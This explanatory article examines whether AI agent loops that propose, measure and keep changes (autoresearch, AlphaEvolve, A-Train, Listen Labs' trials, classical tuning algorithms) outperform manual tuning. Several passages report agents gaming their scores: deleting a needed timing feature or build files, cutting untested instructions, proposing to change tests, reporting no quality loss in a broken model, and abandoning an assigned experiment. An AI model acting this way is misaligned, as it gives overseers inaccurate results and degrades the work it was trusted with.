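# Can automated loops that measure and iterate tune research and business processes faster than people?

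## How a define-measure-iterate loop works

A define-measure-iterate loop repeatedly changes a system, scores each result on a fixed measure and keeps the changes that score better. Factory engineers ran experiments like this before there were computers, and computer scientists have since written search algorithms that pick the next change automatically. In the newer form, an AI agent picks the changes. An agent is a language model that can write code, run it, read the output and repeat this for days unsupervised. When people choose, run and judge every change themselves, the process is called manual tuning.

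The best-known example of the newer form is autoresearch, a small code repository that lets an agent work overnight on improving the training of a small language model. Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, released it in March 2026.

### The parts of the loop

A loop's target is what the people who set it up want from it, such as satisfied customers or a model that does well on new data. A computer can seldom measure the target hundreds of times a night, so the loop optimises a proxy, a number that stands in for the target and is quick to compute. The results depend heavily on how closely the proxy follows the target. This is a concern because a measure tends to stop tracking the target once someone optimises it, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

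The loop also needs a system that the agent may edit and an evaluator, the code or test that computes the proxy, which the agent must not change. Each version the agent proposes is a candidate, and the best version so far is the incumbent. An acceptance rule determines whether a candidate replaces the incumbent. A log records every trial, including failures, so that the agent can draw on earlier trials when it makes new proposals. Each trial has a budget, usually of time, so that no candidate wins merely by using more resources.

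None of this is specific to language models. Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, adapted Karpathy's design to a forecasting problem: how best to combine the predictions of 23 forecasters into a single forecast of economic growth in the euro area. Side by side, the two loops look like this:

| Part | autoresearch | Shin's forecasting loop |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Better and faster training of language models | Better forecasts of euro-area growth |
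| Proxy | Validation bits per byte after five minutes of training | Root-mean-square error over 65 past quarters |
| Editable system | `train.py` | `train.R` |
| Evaluator | Function in `prepare.py` | `prepare.R`, which passes only past data to the script |
| Acceptance rule | Keep if the score falls | Keep if the score falls |
| Log | Results file and version history | Results file and version history |
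| Budget | Five minutes of training per trial, no limit on trials | About 200 trials per search |

The selection set is the data a loop uses to score its candidates. A held-out set is data that nobody uses to choose between candidates, so it is a fairer check on whether a gain is real. Shin added a held-out set and scored on it once, after the search ended. Karpathy's design scores and selects candidates on the same validation text throughout.

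### Keeping what scores better

In its simplest form the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
incumbent  = starting version of the system
best_score = evaluate(incumbent)
log        = [(incumbent, best_score, "keep")]

repeat until the budget runs out or a person stops the loop:
    candidate = propose_change(incumbent, log)
    score     = evaluate(candidate)
    if score < best_score:              # lower is better
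        incumbent, best_score = candidate, score
        outcome = "keep"
    else:
        outcome = "discard"             # go back to the incumbent
    add (candidate, score, outcome) to log
```

This loop is hill climbing, in which each candidate starts from the current best version and replaces it only if it scores higher. The loop cannot keep a change that lowers the score in order to reach a larger gain with a later change, unless the agent happens to put both changes into one candidate. Shin describes this greedy rule as illustrative rather than optimal and suggests evolutionary search and tree search as possible replacements.

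A person, an agent or a classical search algorithm can carry out `propose_change` while the rest of the loop stays the same, which makes it possible to compare them.

The loop also needs a rule for failed runs. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) gave its agents Karpathy's task and specified that a run counts as a failed experiment if it crashes, runs out of memory, exceeds its time limit or prints no readable score, unless the cause is an obvious bug that the agent can fix quickly. Classical algorithms need a numeric score for a failed run. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested several such algorithms on the same task and gave every run that exhausted the memory a score of 100, where a normal score is about 1, so that the algorithms would learn to avoid that region of the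 search space.

The comparison `score < best_score` also does not account for chance. Training the same code twice from different random starting points gives slightly different scores. *AutoScientists* (2026), in which a team of nine agents worked on Karpathy's task, put the standard deviation of this noise at about 0.001. A candidate that beats the best score by less than that may have done so by chance.

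### How Karpathy set it up

Karpathy (2026), in *autoresearch*, keeps the repository down to three files that matter:

- `prepare.py` downloads the training text and builds the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the units (tokens) that the model reads. It also contains the evaluation function and a few constants, such as the time limit. Neither the agent nor the person edits it during a run.
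- `train.py`, about 630 lines long, contains the model, the training procedure and the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters. The agent edits this file and no other.
- `program.md` contains instructions in plain language. A person writes it and revises it between runs.

A walkthrough of the code, *karpathy/autoresearch*, compares `program.md` to a brief for a graduate student. The agent looks at the current state of the repository, changes `train.py` to test an idea, runs it and reads the result. It saves the new version if the score improved and restores the old one if the score worsened. If the run crashed, the agent tries a few fixes before giving up on the idea. It must never stop to ask a human for input.

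The model is tiny by current standards, with about 50 million parameters, but it still has too many possible configurations to test them all. Ferreira and colleagues extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training script. These are settings chosen before training starts, such as the number of layers or the learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters). With only three values for each, there would be 3<sup>14</sup>, or about 4.8 million, combinations, and testing them all at 12 trials an hour would take about 45 years. The agent can also go beyond this list and rewrite the architecture, which makes the search space even larger. The value of the loop therefore depends heavily on how well the proposer chooses what to try next.

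The three-file layout only partly separates the agent from the evaluator. According to *karpathy/autoresearch*, the instructions forbid tampering but no mechanism prevents it. The agent is free to edit `train.py`, which contains both the check that stops training after five minutes and the line that prints the final score. Shin's version is stricter in principle. Only one file may change, so a script can detect an edit to any other file and count the trial as a failure.

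### Bits per byte

The proxy in autoresearch is validation bits per byte, which is how many bits the model needs on average to encode each byte of text that it did not train on. Lower is better. For each token in the validation text, the model gives some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the loss on that token is −ln *p*, in units called nats. The evaluator adds up these losses and converts the sum:

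bits per byte = total loss in nats / (ln 2 × total bytes of text)

Dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits. Uncompressed text takes eight bits per byte, so at a score of 1.0, an ideal compressor built on the model would shrink the text to an eighth of its size.

The score divides loss by bytes because loss per token depends on how long the tokens are. Suppose one tokenizer's tokens average four bytes, and its model has a loss of 2.77 nats per token. That is 4 bits per token, or 1.0 bit per byte. A second tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and its tokens average five bytes. Its model has a loss of 3.47 nats per token, which is 5 bits per token and again 1.0 bit per byte. Measured per token, the second model looks 25% worse, although the two predict the text equally well. Karpathy says the score allows a fair comparison of different architectures because it doesn't depend on vocabulary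 size. The default rules keep the tokenizer fixed, so this probably matters most when a person changes the vocabulary between sessions.

Bits per byte is an imperfect proxy for a model's usefulness. It measures how well the model predicts one particular kind of text, and scores on different datasets are not comparable. Karpathy cut autoresearch down from a larger project, nanochat, which ultimately judges its models on CORE, a combined score over 22 evaluations that include multiple-choice science questions. Karpathy's notes in nanochat's *Leaderboard* describe bits per byte as smoother and less noisy than CORE, and a loop needs a measure like that to tell small improvements apart.

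### What a fixed five minutes rewards

Every trial trains for exactly five minutes, not counting start-up, so the loop runs about 12 trials an hour and about 100 in a night. The README of *nanochat*, which Karpathy released in 2025, lists the rent of a suitable GPU as about $3 an hour. Each trial therefore costs about 25 cents, not including the cost of the agent.

The fixed training time also makes very different candidates comparable. A bigger model does more computation per step, so it would tend to win if every candidate trained for the same number of steps. In a fixed time, it completes fewer steps and wins only if it improves enough per step to make up for that.

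But the five-minute limit favours changes that help the model learn quickly on the machine at hand, and a change that would help only after hours of training looks like a failure. Tan's *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab* reproduces a chart of an early session in which the first improvement the agent kept was to halve the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update of its parameters. The agent cut it from about 524,000 tokens to 262,000, with the note "more steps". A month earlier, Karpathy had doubled the batch size to about a million tokens for a 26-layer model that trains for almost three hours on eight GPUs because, according to nanochat's notes, bigger models work better with larger batches. Each choice suited its own model and training time, so a person who wants a large model cannot simply copy the settings that worked best on a small one.

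Scores also depend on the hardware, and Karpathy accepts as a downside that results from different machines cannot be compared. His starting code scored 0.998 on an Nvidia H100 and about 0.991 when Ferreira and colleagues ran it on an H200, a newer chip, presumably because the H200 gets through more training in five minutes. That difference of 0.007 is about a quarter of the improvement Karpathy's agent made in its best-documented night.

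### Karpathy's own results

In that session, in March 2026, the agent ran 126 experiments on the public version of autoresearch and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The improvement of 0.0282 is just under 3% and about 28 times the noise that *AutoScientists* measured, so luck cannot explain much of the total, even if it explains some of the small steps. The agent had a head start because it began by applying the best findings of an earlier session.

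The result that drew the most attention came from a private version, which worked on a 12-layer nanochat model. Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 helpful changes, which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Karpathy's notes support this. The nanochat leaderboard tracks the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on CORE. The agent's changes cut that time for a 24-layer model from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a 10.9% reduction.

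To turn the improvement into speed on the larger model, Karpathy cut the training text per parameter by about 8%, from 9.5 tokens to 8.7. Five training runs with these settings averaged a CORE score of 0.2690, comfortably above GPT-2's 0.2565, the score to beat. For the previous record, three of seven runs fell below that score, though the average was above it. He did not cut the training text further because the validation score, 0.71808 bits per byte, was only slightly better than the previous record's 0.71854. A second round, for which he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project called modded-nanogpt, reduced the training time to 1.65 hours.

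Most trials failed. In Karpathy's run of about 700 experiments, 20 succeeded, or 2.9%. Success rates were higher in other runs. The early session in Tan's article shows 15 kept versions out of 83, but one is the unmodified starting point, which leaves 14 successes in 82 trials, or 17%. Tan also reports a run on eight GPUs with 29 improvements in 276 experiments, or 10.5%. *AutoScientists* reports 7 successes in 74 trials, or 9.5%, again excluding the starting point. These rates are hard to compare because easy gains tend to come early and long runs use them up. The counts may also measure different things. If the run with 29 improvements was an early stretch of the 700-experiment run, which seems possible, then Karpathy's 20 are what remained after some improvements were discarded, and the acceptance rule had accepted more than 20.

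A low success rate matters little when failed attempts cost so little. Two days on an eight-GPU machine cost about $1,150 at nanochat's rental price. If the whole run used one such machine, each of the 20 changes cost less than $60 in computing.

The agent's findings were mostly unglamorous. According to gu-log's *AI agent started tuning hyperparameters on its own*, which paraphrases Karpathy's posts, one part of the attention mechanism lacked a multiplier and so spread the model's attention too thinly. Another component had no regularisation, which normally keeps parameters from growing too large. A third setting was too conservative because Karpathy had forgotten to tune it. The other findings concerned the optimizer and the starting values of the parameters. An experienced engineer would recognise all of these problems, but Karpathy had thought the project was already fairly well tuned.

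### The same work by hand

Tuning this code by hand is much like running the loop. In the README of *nanochat*, Karpathy says he likes to change something, retrain a 12-layer model for about five minutes and see whether it helped. The loop accepts or rejects a change based on one number, whereas Karpathy looks at several plots at once: the CORE score, memory use, training speed, and the validation score against steps, time and computation. To enter the project, a change must also work for models of every depth, and he may reject a faster version if it makes the code bloated or obscure.

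He had also learned to distrust small-scale results. *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, his account of tuning by hand, mentions an optimizer setting that turned out best for a 20-layer model. He concludes from it that "small-scale tuning doesn't transfer", although he writes elsewhere that many ideas do carry over. It was therefore far from guaranteed that the agent's changes would survive the move from 12 layers to 24, as they did.

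The leaderboard allows a rough comparison between people and the agent. Between late January and early March 2026, people cut the time from 3.04 hours to 2.02. Lower-precision arithmetic took off 4%, and doubling the batch took off another 5%. By far the largest gain, 27%, came from a new training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Karpathy had tried many times to replace the dataset without success before another contributor found one that worked. The agent then cut the time by a further 11% after two days of unattended work, more than either of the two earlier adjustments to the training itself. However, the rules of the public autoresearch would not have allowed the largest gain, because the agent may not change the data.

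### Three views of what loops can do

Karpathy, as quoted by Kahn, holds that a swarm of agents can take on "*any* metric you care about that is reasonably efficient to evaluate". Sceptics say older search algorithms already do the job, and Ferreira and colleagues found that the best of them did at least as well on Karpathy's own task as agents working alone. Others doubt the gains themselves. They argue that loops improve the score more than the goal behind it because no part of the loop checks whether the score reflects what people wanted, as *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) found when agents modified a small vision-language model.

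## The view that agents can tune anything measurable

Karpathy extends his claim to metrics that are too slow to evaluate directly. For these, he says, agents can use a faster stand-in, such as the score of a smaller network. Kahn also quotes Karpathy's prediction that "all LLM frontier labs", the companies that train the most capable models, "will do this". Karpathy envisions a swarm of agents tuning small models together. The most promising ideas would move up to larger and larger models, and people could contribute at the edges if they wanted to. He grants that this is "a lot more complex at scale", since a frontier lab's training code is vastly longer than the 630 lines his agent handled, but he calls the rest "just engineering".

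Others extend the claim well beyond model training. WPP Research, part of the advertising group WPP, suggests using the same set-up on models that forecast figures such as sales, on prompts, on trading strategies tested on past prices, and on any code that has a test suite. An engineer writing on Shopify's engineering blog argues that companies have plenty of work, such as shortening software build times, that everyone thinks is worthwhile but nobody schedules, because it is dull and competes with new features. An agent has no competing deadlines. Whether a specialist could do this work better matters less, since no specialist was going to do it.

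### Many trials, few hits

The case for loops rests largely on volume. An agent can be wrong far more often than a person and still come out ahead, because it tries so many more things. As a rough formula:

total gain ≈ trials per day × share of trials that succeed × average gain per success × days before returns run out

Suppose a person runs 10 trials a day and 20% of them succeed, while an agent runs 100 a day and only 5% succeed. Each success improves the score by 0.1%. The person then finds two improvements a day and the agent finds five. The table shows the results over 20 days, along with three cases in which the agent does worse than the person. All the figures are illustrative.

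| Case | Trials per day | Success rate | Gain per success | Days | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 10 | 20% | 0.1% | 20 | 4% |
| Agent | 100 | 5% | 0.1% | 20 | 10% |
| Agent with poor ideas | 100 | 1% | 0.1% | 20 | 2% |
| Agent that runs out of ideas | 100 | 5% | 0.1% | 5 | 2.5% |
| Agent with a two-hour test | 12 | 5% | 0.1% | 20 | 1.2% |

With ten times as many trials, the agent breaks even at a tenth of the person's success rate, which is 2% here. Karpathy's long run, at 2.9%, would be slightly above break-even. The agent also does worse than the person if its average improvement is less than 40% as large as theirs.

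The agent that runs out of ideas is ahead for the first 12 days, and then the person overtakes it. Running out of ideas seems to be a real constraint. daily.dev's *Autoresearch on an old research idea* summarises how a developer gave an agent an old machine-learning project. In 42 experiments over a single day, the agent cut the project's error measure, mean rank, from 344.68 to 157.43. The biggest gain came from a one-time fix to a bug the agent spotted in the handling of one parameter. The gains shrank markedly once the agent moved on to architecture changes and bolder ideas.

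In the last row, each test takes two hours, so one machine can complete only 12 a day, whether an agent or a person proposes them. The agent's speed therefore helps little, and the person does better because of better judgment. Running tests in parallel on more machines removes this limit but costs more, and Karpathy's swarm depends on doing this.

The formula leaves out the cost of the person. An agent that stops at 2.5% after a few hundred dollars of computing may still be better value than an engineer who gets further in 20 paid days. The formula also counts only real improvements, so a loop that keeps candidates that scored well by chance will look more productive than it is.

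### Shopify's template engine

The best-known business case comes from Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify. In 2005 he wrote the first version of Liquid, the software that turns a shop's page templates into finished web pages. In March 2026 he had an agent try to make it faster. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows such projects, says the set-up consisted of a file of instructions and a script that ran Liquid's 974 tests and then timed a benchmark. The tests checked that the pages still came out right, and the benchmark measured how long Liquid took to parse the templates (work out their structure) and render them (fill in the content).

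After about 120 experiments in two days, Lütke had 93 saved changes. Together they made parsing and rendering 53% faster and cut memory allocations, a program's requests for space for new objects, by 61%. The individual changes were small. One replaced a general-purpose text scanner with a direct search for particular bytes, which cut parsing time by about 12%. Another stored the numbers 0 to 999 as text in advance, so Liquid no longer had to create that text 267 times per page. Willison finds the combined improvement impressive for code that hundreds of contributors had worked on over 20 years.

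A Hacker News commenter called Denzel was less impressed, saying the optimisations were so basic that a performance engineer would find them within a day or two, and asking whether anyone had ever worked seriously on Liquid's speed. Willison replied with a guess that the run had cost a few hundred dollars at most, less than a day or two of such an engineer's time. Both may well be right. If so, the episode is good evidence that a loop can do neglected work cheaply, but only weak evidence that it can outdo a specialist.

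Lütke himself called the result "probably somewhat overfit", meaning that some of the gain may be peculiar to the benchmark. Part of the gain held up in someone else's test. In *Another template tokenizer implementation*, jg-rp (2026) timed the step that cuts a template into pieces. The released version of Liquid took 376 microseconds and Lütke's version took 219, or 42% less. jg-rp's own version, which uses the same byte-level approach, took 196 microseconds, so the agent had found a good approach but not the best version of it. jg-rp's version was also the only one of the three to beat a method from an older release of Liquid when jg-rp turned off Ruby's just-in-time compiler, which speeds up programs as they run.

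Lütke's changes don't appear to have gone into the product quickly. In early April 2026, cpakman (2026) proposed in *Performance* to replace the same kind of text scanner in Liquid's main code and measured an 11% saving in parsing and rendering time, so the main code still had room for such gains. In June, the newest release listed on Ecosyste.ms was 5.12.0, the version jg-rp had used as the slower baseline. The benefit to shoppers is even less certain, because Lütke's agent worked on the Ruby version of Liquid, and at least one part of Liquid, filtering, runs in Rust on Shopify's platform, according to the company's developer guide *Liquid performance patterns*.

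Lütke had earlier tried autoresearch on an AI model trained with internal company data. He told the agent to improve quality and speed, and reported a 19% performance gain after 37 experiments overnight. This gain is hard to interpret because "performance" could mean quality, speed or a mix of the two, and it was measured with the same score the agent was optimising.

The build-time project on Shopify's engineering blog is more informative, because the engineer first tried an agent without a loop. When asked only to speed up the build of Polaris, a set of interface components, the agent produced a version that did not build. With a loop and a measured starting time of 19.1 seconds, the agent made the build 65% faster. It found that one check prepared files that a later step prepared again, and that another step processed 580 files when only 105 needed it. It also tried deleting many files,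 which made the build faster but useless, so the engineer discarded such hacks and kept the other changes.

### AlphaEvolve

Google had a more elaborate version of the loop in use well before Karpathy published his. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced a system of that name which combines the company's Gemini language models with automatic evaluators. It works by evolutionary search, and the individuals that evolve are programs:

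1. A person supplies a working program and an evaluator that scores any version of it.
2. The system selects some earlier versions, favouring those with high scores, and puts them into a prompt.
3. Gemini reads them and proposes changes, which produce a new version.
4. The evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the system stores it as a possible parent for later ones.

AlphaEvolve differs from Karpathy's loop mainly in keeping a population of programs, so a version that scores slightly worse than the best can survive and lead to a better one later.

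By May 2025, Google had deployed algorithms from AlphaEvolve in its data centres, chip design and AI training (AIwire, 2025), so Karpathy's prediction about frontier labs had partly come true ten months before he made it. *AlphaEvolve Paid Back Its R&D Bill in Year One* (Nestler, 2026) lists the best-known results, including the recovery of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity and a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs 7 multiplications for 2×2 matrices and therefore 7 × 7 = 49 for 4×4.

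A small gain is worth more when it applies to more machines, which is a point in favour of loops that the throughput formula leaves out. A gain of 0.7 percent would hardly be worth a specialist's attention in most companies, but it is worth a great deal at Google's size.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a review after one year, extends the list to science and to other companies. AlphaEvolve reduced errors in detecting DNA variants by 30%, and the payments company Klarna doubled the speed of training a model. Tech Jacks Solutions gives two more of the figures: AlphaEvolve cut surplus writing to disk in Spanner, Google's database, by 20%, and it raised the rate at which a model finds workable solutions to a power-grid problem from 14% to over 88%. Google describes the grid work as a demonstration in simulation, so it is some way from changing a real grid. Outside companies can now run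 such searches themselves. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview in December 2025, and the service became generally available in July 2026.

In Google DeepMind's latest result of this kind, from November 2026, teams of Gemini 4 agents improved well-known algorithms for quantum computers (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026, *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*). For a calculation relevant to fusion energy, the agents cut the computation required by a factor of 11.8 and the memory from 5,650 error-corrected qubits to 4,338. They also made arcsin, a routine that many quantum algorithms use, 290 times faster. The work relied on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification requires. The task suits an automated loop well because verification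 prevents agents from gaining speed by getting the answer slightly wrong, and a design's qubits and operations can be counted without a quantum computer.

### When a search pays for itself

A loop that speeds something up also uses computing time of its own, and Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A-Train*, worked out when the saving covers it. Their system, which comes from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, lets one agent rewrite the code that trains a model. Karpathy's agent gets the best score it can in a fixed time. A-Train does the reverse: it fixes the quality that the model must reach and minimises the time it takes to get there. In slightly simplified form, its accounting is:

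net saving = (old time per run − new time per run) × number of future runs − time spent testing candidates

On one of the test tasks, fine-tuning a 1.7-billion-parameter language model on programming examples, the standard training code took 3,224 seconds after careful tuning. The agent's version took 229 seconds, 14.1 times as fast, which saves 0.83 hours per run. Testing candidates during the search took 23 hours on the same type of GPU, so after 28 runs the search has saved more GPU time than it used. Including the $102 in language model fees, at $3 per GPU hour, would raise the break-even point to roughly 70 runs. The search is therefore worthwhile for a company that fine-tunes the same model for one client after another, but not for a team that trains it only once.

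The design guards against several ways a score can mislead. The agent never sees the data used to test its code, and it learns only roughly how well the code did. It cannot tune the learning rate and similar settings, because Chen and colleagues found that agents otherwise spent much of the search on these easy gains. A second language model checks each change for violations such as shortening the training examples. The reported speedups come from tests on new datasets after the search ended. For four searches, they range from 3.77 to 14.1 times on the main test, but they can be much smaller on other data. One trainer was 7.64 times as fast as the standard code on programming examples and 2.07 times as fast on long documents.

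Results were worse on unfamiliar machines and models. A trainer the agent had developed on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory crashed on one with 32 until the researchers adjusted it by hand. Another, validated only on models of a conventional design, produced correct results on a hybrid model but ran at 0.36 times the normal speed. A-Train supports Karpathy's view of what agents can do with training code, but it doesn't yet show that the view holds at the scale of a frontier lab, because all the models were small and each was trained on a single device.

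Chen and colleagues gave the agent no prescribed workflow because they expect better models to make better choices on their own. That seems reasonable given recent results. For example, EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* reports that an agent with up to 12 hours per program beat the experts' versions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks.

### From query times to written reports

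Most of these cases concern speed. Listen Labs' *Autoresearch At Listen* covers a wider range. The company, which uses AI to conduct customer interviews, tried loops on four parts of its product, with increasingly subjective measures of quality.

The simplest was database query time. An agent with a timing script more than doubled the speed with little trouble. The fastest code was sometimes too convoluted to maintain, so people rejected or tidied up some of the changes.

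The second task was to identify emotions in videos of interviews. An F-beta score measured how well the software's output matched people's labels for a set of videos, combining the share of labelled emotions it found with the share of its findings that were correct. The software also has to report when each emotion occurs, but the score did not cover timing. The agent removed the timing feature, even though the code it had read showed that the product needed it, and the score rose by a few percentage points.

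The third is an assistant that answers clients' questions about their interviews. These questions have no single right answer, so Listen Labs wrote pass-or-fail criteria for each test question, such as that a video clip must last less than 30 seconds, and had a language model judge the answers. The agent shortened and clarified the assistant's instructions, which nearly eliminated a persistent fault in which the assistant quoted bare numbers instead of linking to live data. But the agent also tended to cut instructions for any feature that the test questions did not cover, and unless told otherwise it might propose changing the tests. Many of the failures that the judge reported were the judge's own mistakes, and after it was corrected, new scores could not be compared with old ones. One evaluation took about two hours, and the company never found a good way to shorten it.

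The fourth was the quality of written reports. Language models were poor at scoring these on a scale, so Listen Labs had a model choose the better of two reports, one from the current version of the software and one from the candidate. This worked "surprisingly well", although the order of the reports can affect the result. Listen Labs runs each comparison in both orders and calls it a tie if the result changes. A model may also rate A above B, B above C and C above A, in which case a loop could keep returning to the same versions while rating each change as an improvement.

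Listen Labs concludes that improving code against a well-defined metric is "mostly a solved problem". Of its own four cases, the one on query times best supports this. In the other three, people had to design the measure, repair it and check what else had changed, which is a good part of the work of manual tuning.

### A file compressor for $40

Companies have reasons to publicise their successes, so small trials by sceptics are useful. Smith (2026), in *Autoresearch, Claude and Constrained Optimization*, distrusts claims that AI does the work of dozens of people and wanted to try it on a problem outside machine learning, so he chose file compression. The score was the total size of a set of compressed files divided by their original size. A candidate also had to restore every file exactly and finish each step within 300 seconds.

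The agent started from a program that only copied files. On its first attempt it wrote its own version of LZSS, a standard method that replaces repeated passages with short references to earlier ones, and it spent the next nine attempts refining it. Each attempt cost about $4. Smith approved every plan after a quick look and changed none, though he thinks stepping in would have helped a few times. The trial took about two weeks, mainly because he was conserving his subscription's usage. The general argument relies on running many attempts, but this trial averaged less than one a day. The trial is better evidence that an agent can build a workable program from scratch than that it can improve a good one.

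Smith also noticed that the choice of score mattered. A score based on total sizes gives large files most of the weight. Shrinking a 150-megabyte file by a further 1% saves 1.5 megabytes, more than the loop could save by reducing a one-megabyte file to nothing. Averaging the percentages for each file would have counted every file equally and rewarded different improvements.

### What the successes have in common

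These loops had tests that were fast and repeatable and used few resources. Liquid's benchmark and a Polaris build each take seconds, and measuring a compressed file always gives the same size. Listen Labs had the most trouble where an evaluation took two hours and the judge made mistakes. A-Train's tests were slower than most, so the agent kept working while they ran.

The changes were also easy to reverse, because the agents edited code or designs and the previous version could be restored quickly. Listen Labs gave its agent a copy of the database so that a bad candidate could not damage the real one. None of these loops experimented directly on things a business cannot take back, such as an email to its customers or a price they have already seen.

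Finally, the score closely matched the goal. Lütke wanted Liquid to run faster, and separate tests checked that its output remained correct. The same approach can fail when such tests are limited, as Willison's account of another project shows. Dan Woods, a developer, had an agent run 90 experiments to get a very large language model working on a laptop. The model reached 5.5 tokens per second, partly because most of its parameters were stored in two bits each, and the agent reported no visible loss of quality. Woods later found that the two-bit version could no longer use tools reliably. The four-bit version that replaced it ran at 4.36 tokens per second, about a fifth slower.

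Even with a suitable score, someone has to keep the agent on the task. In *How to stop your autoresearch loop from cheating* (2026), the chip company Cerebras describes running 71 experiments on two problems. It got reliable findings when it defined the task narrowly. With looser instructions, the agent strayed from the task within hours, and one morning the researchers found that it had dropped their experiment and begun one of its own.

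## The view that older search algorithms already do this

Kahn reports that some critics replied that Karpathy had merely rediscovered part of automated machine learning (AutoML), which researchers at Google, Microsoft and other companies had used for years. AutoML software also runs experiments in a loop to find better data, settings or model designs.

Researchers developed much of AutoML in the 2010s. Bergstra and colleagues published the tree-structured Parzen estimator, one of its standard tuning algorithms, in 2011. Auto-sklearn (2015) searched over combinations of data preparation and simple models. In 2017, Barret Zoph and Quoc Le used one neural network to design others, an approach called neural architecture search.

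Karpathy answered that the architecture search of that time was "totally useless by comparison" with "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code, learning from previous experiments" and able to use the internet. His reply doesn't address the algorithms that tune a list of settings, which are the stronger alternatives, but it points to a limit that also applies to them. *RecHarness* (2026) explains that AutoML works within a space that someone has defined in advance, so it struggles with changes such as redesigning the loss function, the quantity that training minimises.

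### Random search, TPE and CMA-ES

These three algorithms need a list of settings and a range for each. They work only from the values tried and the resulting scores, with no information about what the settings mean.

Random search draws every setting at random from its range and ignores all earlier results. It still has an advantage over a grid when only one of two settings matters. If that setting is the learning rate, nine random trials test nine values of it, while a three-by-three grid tests only three.

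The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE) stores every trial and uses them all to estimate where good values lie:

1. It runs some random trials, for example 20.
2. It ranks all trials so far and splits them into a small good group, such as the best tenth, and the rest.
3. For each setting, it estimates how common each value *x* is in the good group, *l*(*x*), and in the rest, *g*(*x*).
4. It draws several values from the good group's distribution and tries the one with the highest ratio *l*(*x*)/*g*(*x*).
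5. It adds the result to the record and returns to step 2.

The ratio is a measure of how much improvement to expect. If the good group makes up a share γ of all trials, then

expected improvement ∝ 1 / (γ + (1 − γ) × *g*(*x*)/*l*(*x*))

Suppose γ is 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.03 is six times as common in the good group as in the rest. The formula gives 1/(0.1 + 0.9/6) = 4. A learning rate that is equally common in both groups gets 1, so TPE treats 0.03 as four times as promising. The usual version handles each setting separately, so it can miss two values that work well only together.

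CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, can pick up such combinations. Instead of storing every trial, it summarises them as a bell-shaped cloud of promising configurations. The cloud has a centre (the mean *m*), an overall width (the step size σ) and a shape (the covariance matrix *C*), which describes how settings should vary together. Each round has four steps:

1. CMA-ES draws a batch of candidates from the cloud.
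2. It ranks them by score.
3. It moves the centre to a weighted average of the better ones.
4. It stretches the cloud in the directions that produced good candidates. It also widens the cloud if the centre keeps moving the same way and narrows it if the moves cancel out.

For example, if deeper models do well only with lower learning rates, the cloud of candidates tilts so that later ones tend to combine greater depth with a lower learning rate. The drawback is that the algorithm updates only after each batch. With 14 settings, a standard batch has 11 candidates, so 330 trials allow only 30 updates.

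### Nine methods on Karpathy's task

In March 2026, Ferreira and colleagues tested the critics' claim by running nine methods on the autoresearch task. Four were classical: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a collection of decision trees. Four relied on a language model. One of these was an agent that rewrites `train.py`, as Karpathy's does. Another could only set 14 hyperparameters taken from that file. The other two were versions of LLAMBO, which uses a language model to predict how well candidates will score. The ninth, Centaur, is a hybrid of the two types.

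The 14 settings cover the model's size, batch sizes, learning rates and their schedule, weight decay, and the pattern of short and long attention windows, which limit how much earlier text each layer can use. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, enough for about 290 full trials, and ran with three random seeds. All started from Karpathy's default settings, which scored about 0.991 (lower is better). The main language model was Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights, but some methods also ran with stronger models. The table gives the main results.

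| Method | Language model | Best score, average of three seeds | Standard deviation | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centaur | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 | 0.0012 | 17% |
| TPE | none | 0.9768 | 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 | 0.0027 | 5% |
| CMA-ES | none | 0.9785 | 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 | 0.0046 | 12% |
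| Random search | none | 0.9873 | 0.0021 | 56% |
| Agent confined to the 14 settings | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9904 | 0.0002 | 1% |

TPE and CMA-ES did far better than random search, so both were learning from their trials. The confined agent barely improved on the starting score. An agent that used the same Qwen model but was free to edit code scored 0.009 better, but classical methods found equally good settings about four times as fast.

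Ferreira and colleagues emphasize memory failures. A trial crashes if its model or batch is too large for the 80 gigabytes of GPU memory allowed, and the penalty score for a crash steers TPE and CMA-ES away from similar trials. TPE puts the crash in its poor group, which makes it less likely to try similar values. CMA-ES ranks the crash last and moves the centre of its search elsewhere. The two LLAMBO versions crashed in 48% and 61% of trials, about as often as random search, and Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the language model failed to learn from its record. That conclusion is fair for the first version, but the second version hid failed trials from the model, so its crash rate is poor evidence of what a model can learn.

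Crashes explain only part of the ranking. Each crash took under 30 seconds, so random search still completed about 250 successful trials, compared with about 280 for TPE. The confined agent almost never crashed, yet it came last of the nine. Its changes from one trial to the next were about a seventh the size of TPE's, so it stayed close to where it began.

### Centaur

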